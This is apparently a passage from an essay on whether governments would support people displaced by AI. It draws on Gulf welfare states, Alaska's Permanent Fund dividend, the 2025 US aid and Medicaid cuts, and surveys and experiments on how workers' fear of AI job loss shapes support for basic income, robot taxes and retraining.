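Saudi concessions became less secure once the danger passed and oil prices fell. In 2016 the government cut state employees' allowances, but restored them within seven months. In 2020 it ended a cost-of-living payment and tripled the sales tax to 15 percent. This fits the pattern Piven and Cloward described in American poor relief, although falling revenue would have put pressure on any government, including an elected one.

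### How far the Gulf can serve as a model

Generous support is cheap for Gulf states because they have few citizens, but AI could make it cheap for large countries too. American GDP is roughly $90,000 per person. If it rose tenfold, paying every American as much as Kuwait spends per citizen on salaries and subsidies would take about 5 percent of GDP.

The politics of the Gulf states may be harder to copy. A ruler with a few hundred thousand citizens can know the leading families and employ someone from most households. In countries where most residents are foreign, the ruler can also rely on citizens for loyal support. The government of a large automated country would have no foreign majority and might not need human police, so it would have less use for its citizens' loyalty than Gulf rulers do.

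The United States keeps bases in Qatar, Kuwait and the Emirates, and in 1991 it led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. This protection has let Gulf rulers manage without mass armies of citizens, which makes the Gulf states a better guide to a world with automated weapons. But a protector can also make demands. American pressure helped bring back Kuwait's parliament after the war, according to the Arab Center Washington DC, whereas the United States barely responded to the parliament's suspension in 2024. A country that led the world in AI would have no protector to pressure its government.

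### Workers the Gulf needs but does not support

Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to picture life after automation, with machines in place of migrants. They report that migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce and that only citizens qualify for most benefits, including a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. In 2021, Qatar introduced a minimum wage for all workers of 1,000 riyals a month, or about $275, plus food and housing. The lowest pension for a citizen is about twenty times the lowest cash wage for a migrant.

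These figures are the opposite of what we would expect if usefulness produced social provision. Migrants built Qatar's stadiums and run its hospitals, and their employers would be helpless if they all left. But the migrants can't easily use that leverage, because they aren't allowed to join unions, the law has long tied their right to stay to an employer, and other people from South Asia and Africa are waiting to replace them.

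Industrial-need theory assumes that employers have to look after their workers. But a Gulf employer can send a sick construction worker home and hire a healthy 25-year-old. Another country paid for the new worker's schooling and will have to support them in old age. The theory therefore works best where employers can't import replacements. Labor-power theory explains this case better, because it assumes that work gives people leverage only when they can organize to withhold it.

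Migrants in Qatar did gain something from outside attention. Before it hosted the 2022 World Cup, the country faced a complaint at the International Labour Organization and years of bad publicity. Besides introducing the minimum wage, it let most workers change jobs without their employer's permission, although enforcement has been patchy. The migrants, who couldn't vote or strike, made modest gains that depended on Qatar caring about its reputation.

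If AI systems replaced Qatar's migrant workers, Qatari citizens might notice little difference. The migrants would lose their wages and have no claim on the government of the country they built. For most of the world's population, the migrants are probably a more relevant comparison than the citizens with pensions.

### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an equal share of its oil wealth since 1982, with no work or means test. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund, which invests part of the oil revenue. The first dividend law, in 1980, would have given each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck it down, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. The legislature then made the payments equal.

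| Year | Payment per person | How the state set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | Legislature, for the first payment |
| 1984 | $331 | Legal formula |
| 1990 | $953 | Legal formula |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Legal formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor vetoed about half |
| 2017 | $1,100 | Legislature; the formula would have paid about $2,350 |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislature, including energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature; the formula would have paid about $3,900 |
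| 2026 | $1,200 | Legislature, including energy relief; the formula would have paid about $3,900 |

Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest in Alaska's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The fund was healthy, with about $83 billion. Lawmakers cut the dividend because oil revenue had fallen and they wanted the fund's earnings for schools, health care and other services. The fund now pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations in an ordinary year, according to Brooks's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The dividend formula is still in the law, but legislators don't have to follow it.

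This choice is hard to explain with voting theory. Alaska has no state income tax, but it could have introduced one instead. At the 2026 figures, a family of four receives $10,800 less than it would under the formula. If a flat income tax had raised the same amount per resident, a family of four with 70 percent of the average income would have paid $7,560, which is $3,240 less than it loses from the dividend cut (leaving aside federal tax). The median voter should therefore have preferred the tax. Keithley (2026), who campaigns for full dividends, argues in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* that the cuts take more from 80 percent of Alaskan families than the alternatives would.

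Pierson's account of why cuts are hard also implies that the dividend should be nearly untouchable, since almost every voter gets it and can see exactly how much it has shrunk. Lawmakers do seem to worry about how voters will react. They have paid more in each election year since 2022 than in the year before, though the increase in 2026 was only the $200 of energy relief. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship on a promise of full dividends, but the legislature wouldn't fund them.

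Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin's idea may explain why voters haven't forced the state to follow the dividend law again. Most Alaskan adults have a job, so for them the dividend is welcome extra income and only one of many things they vote on, along with schools, roads and fishing rules. People who had nothing else to live on would follow it much more closely. Alaska is therefore a poor guide to the size of a future basic income, though it is useful for deciding how to design one in law. The constitution protects the fund's principal, and that protection has survived every budget crisis. The dividend was set only by ordinary law, which the state stopped following after one governor's veto.

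### American aid and other cuts in 2025

In March 2025, less than two months after President Donald Trump returned to office, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was canceling 83 percent of the programs of USAID, the main U.S. aid agency. The canceled programs included clinics, food supplies and disease control. Foreign aid had made up only about 1 percent of federal spending, so the cuts reduced total spending very little.

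Leicht's warning about these cuts is easier to judge beside what the same president and Congress did that year to groups at home.

| Group | Votes in US elections | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People abroad who relied on American aid | None | The government canceled most USAID programs within weeks |
| Poor adults under 65 with public health insurance | Yes, but with low turnout | Congress cut planned federal Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years |
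| People aged 65 and over | Yes, with high turnout | Congress left Social Security benefits alone and gave many older people a new tax deduction |

Voting theory predicts this order, but the groups differ in other ways. Social Security benefits are a legal entitlement, while officials could cancel the contracts that delivered much of the aid, so the president could stop it without a new law. Voters also tend to feel less obligation to foreigners. People who can't vote sometimes have the backing of people who can. In July 2025 senators removed a $400 million cut to the American program against HIV abroad from a larger package of cuts, partly because some religious conservatives had long supported the program.

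Displaced workers would start out closest to the middle row because they would be working-age voters without jobs. The 2025 law requires many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. Congress set the rule's deadline at the start of 2027, after the midterm elections, which suggests that its members expected some of those affected to vote. The rule is also based on the assumption that they can find work.

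## Surveys of what voters want as AI spreads

Voting theory predicts more welfare provision only if people who lose out to AI ask for it. Few people have permanently lost their work to AI yet, so researchers have mostly asked employed people whether they expect to lose their jobs and what they want the government to do.

### What worried workers ask for

The widest evidence comes from Risks that Matter, an OECD survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 countries, run in November and December 2024. About a third of workers thought it likely or very likely that an AI tool like ChatGPT would take over their job or job opportunities within five years. The share was over half in Turkey and South Korea but about a fifth in Estonia and Austria. Thomas reports in *Socio‑economic risks in a changing world* that such worries hardly varied with education.

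Respondents also said which policies they would support to deal with technological change at work. One was a robot tax, which firms would pay when they replace people with machines. The estimates below hold education, income, job security, sex and age constant:

| Policy | Support among workers who expect AI to take their job | Support among other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot taxes | About 60% | About 47% |
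| Basic income | About 55% | About 50% |
| More retraining for adults | About 53% | Over 60% |
| Higher unemployment benefits | Nearly half | Slightly fewer |

These results support voting theory only weakly. Worried workers were a little more likely to want a basic income and hardly more likely to want better unemployment benefits. The biggest difference was over robot taxes. These could fund benefits, but they would also make automation more expensive, so many people may see them as a way to keep their jobs. Retraining takes a long time to help, which may be why it appeals less to people who expect to lose their job soon.

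Even if fear causes these differences, more fear wouldn't change overall support much. If every worker shared it, support for a basic income would rise from about 52 to 55 percent, and support for robot taxes from about 51 to 60 percent.

Voters also disagreed about what kind of help to give. People who thought many claimants don't deserve their benefits were more likely to support robot taxes and retraining, and less likely to support a basic income or higher unemployment benefits. Richer people were also less supportive of both payments. The median-voter model assumes that people disagree only about how much to redistribute. If they also disagree about whether to protect jobs or pay people without them, a majority could want more support without agreeing on any program.

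In countries with high social spending, worried workers were less likely to want a basic income or higher unemployment benefits. The pattern was weaker for retraining and absent for robot taxes. Voting theory can explain this, because people with good protection have less need for more. But existing protection may be of little use after full automation if it depends on a record of paid work, and voters in generous countries may not notice this until they need it.

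### Why exposed workers may want less

Ranjit Lall of the University of Oxford reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*. Lall looked at exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, rather than asking people whether they were afraid. The study combines observational data on occupations and political views in western Europe with an experiment. People in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, which has become friendlier to welfare. They were more supportive of the mainstream right.

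Lall's explanation is that these workers expect AI to raise their pay more than it endangers their jobs. Lall cites a well-known index of exposure to AI by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, which compares what AI can do with the abilities each occupation requires. A high score could mean that AI will replace the workers or make them more productive.

Both findings can be true. Suppose all accountants earn 100. AI will raise this to 120 for those who keep their jobs, and those who lose them will live on 40. An accountant who sees a 5 percent risk of losing the job expects 116 on average, and one who sees a 30 percent risk expects 96. If two thirds of accountants see the lower risk and the rest see the higher one, the average accountant expects about 109. A comparison of occupations would then show accountants turning against redistribution, even though the third who see the higher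 risk have more reason to want it.

Respondents to the OECD survey had mixed expectations about technology. Thomas reports that 57 percent of workers thought it would help their job fit better with their private life, and 53 percent thought it would make their work less boring or stressful. Among all respondents, 68 percent expected AI to increase unemployment, while 40 percent expected it to create more jobs.

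Other European evidence conflicts with Lall's findings about the populist right. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* covers 26 countries and finds more support for radical right parties among workers exposed to AI. It measures exposure by comparing patents with the tasks in each occupation. Its surveys ran from 2016 to 2022, before ChatGPT was available, so few respondents could have known from experience whether AI would help them at work. The different measures of exposure may also explain some of the disagreement.

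### AI hiring and the Democratic vote

Balcázar, who earlier studied how robots weakened American unions, also co-wrote *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcázar and colleagues, 2025). The team used job advertisements to measure how much AI hiring added to the demand for labor in each US county. They then compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, treating the release of ChatGPT in between as an unexpected shock.

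A typical increase in AI hiring, about one more AI job per thousand vacancies, raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. Antoniades and colleagues argue that moderate voters rewarded the party in power for a better local economy, and that the new jobs attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic.

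One vacancy in a thousand could hardly change so many votes by itself, so the estimate may partly reflect a wider boom in the places where AI firms were hiring. It also isn't evidence that voters wanted more redistribution. A Democrat was president at the time, and voters may have been rewarding the party in power for good times, which would have helped the Republicans under a Republican president.

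But the study does suggest that voters respond to what AI has already done to their local economy, which so far has mostly meant growth. Antoniades and colleagues doubt that experiments that ask people to imagine losing their jobs can predict real votes. They point to Andrew Yang, who centered his 2020 presidential campaign on technological unemployment and won over few voters.

### What warnings about AI change

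In an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, 2,440 American adults either read nothing about AI timelines or read that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The warnings made people more concerned about unemployment but did not change their support for a basic income, limits on automation or retraining. Earlier dates generally had no more effect than later ones. Lewis (2025) reproduces Menon and Zhang's summary in *Real Work*.

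Massimo Anelli and colleagues gave workers a more vivid warning by showing them videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. This is close to the OECD pattern, and because the researchers chose who saw the videos, existing political views are unlikely to explain it.

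Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

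All three statements slightly increased support for redistribution, including the one that promised new jobs and higher productivity. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want redistribution only when they expect to lose out. Perhaps any discussion of large economic change makes people think about who will share in the gains.

### Polls on sharing the wealth from AI

Many Americans support public ownership of part of the AI industry. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the biggest AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about the plan that week. Support was 64 percent among the half who were told that Sanders had proposed it and 69 percent among the half who were told only that "a Senator" had. Chance could explain the gap in samples of this size. Even among Republicans who were told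 that the plan was Sanders's, 48 percent supported it.

Support looks weaker when people can choose from a list. Earlier that month, respondents in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) could tick every policy they would ask lawmakers to adopt. Only 39.9 percent ticked the most popular one, a tax to fund a dividend, though just 8.7 percent wanted lawmakers to do nothing. The stock question had offered no "don't know" option. When Verasight did not name the senator, only 21 percent strongly supported the plan.

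Polls also differ on whether people prefer money or help with work. JUST Capital found that 65 percent of Americans, including 62 percent of Republicans, thought everyone should benefit financially from the wealth that AI companies generate. Most groups' first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The policy group CSAIP and the polling firm Blue Rose Research tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 Americans, who read short arguments for and against each one. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) found that 61 policies still had more supporters than opponents, but training and other labor-market policies did considerably better than income support, taxes or public ownership.

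The questions partly explain the difference. JUST Capital asked people how to share wealth that already existed, and nearly everyone can use cash. CSAIP asked about ways to deal with disruption while most people still had jobs to protect. Worry about jobs may also help explain why Americans in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted AI development to slow down but not stop.

### Whether an income would be enough

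Some people want to keep working even if they don't need the money. *What is Work For?* surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Most workers would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. That share was about the same among rich and poor workers. People who mainly valued the work itself asked for more to leave than those who worked mainly for the pay.

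Workers who thought AI was likely to take their job asked for slightly less money to quit, by 2 to 4 percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. This doesn't necessarily contradict voting theory, because the question was about the payment people would accept to quit, not the benefit they would vote for. Someone who expects to lose a job soon gives up less by leaving it now. Pessimistic people may also be more likely both to expect automation and to ask for less.

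In the survey, people who worked mainly for money supported redistribution most. When people expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, the belief that the political system is rigged rose most among those who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status. This raises a different problem for the theory, because larger payments might not win the votes of people who fear losing things an income wouldn't replace.

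Outside these four countries, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* found a similar preference for work over a basic income. Its respondents were mostly heavy users of AI, and 40 percent expected automation to take their own job within a decade.

### From answers to votes, and from votes to laws

In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 43 percent of people said they would sign an online petition about AI, but only about 3 percent followed the link and signed. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points. All the statements tended to bring opposing sides closer together. Parties looking for issues to rouse their supporters may therefore see little to gain from AI, which would help explain why it had hardly featured in their platforms.

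Americans may be starting to divide by party over AI. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found no clear partisan difference through 2025 in Americans' fear of losing their jobs to AI, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026. If the parties take opposing positions, voters will be able to choose between them, but some may reject policies they now like because the other party supports them.

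Support also depends on who pays. Seven in ten people in the OECD survey wanted their government to do more for their household's economic security, but their willingness to pay more for social programs had declined. Most of them still earned taxable wages, so people without wages might answer differently.

The OECD asked only employed people about losing a job to AI, so its survey shows what workers want when they may lose their wages, but not what they would want after years without them. Permanent joblessness could make a basic income the deciding issue for voters who now support it only mildly. It could also keep them from voting at all, as the fall in turnout in American counties with more robots suggests.
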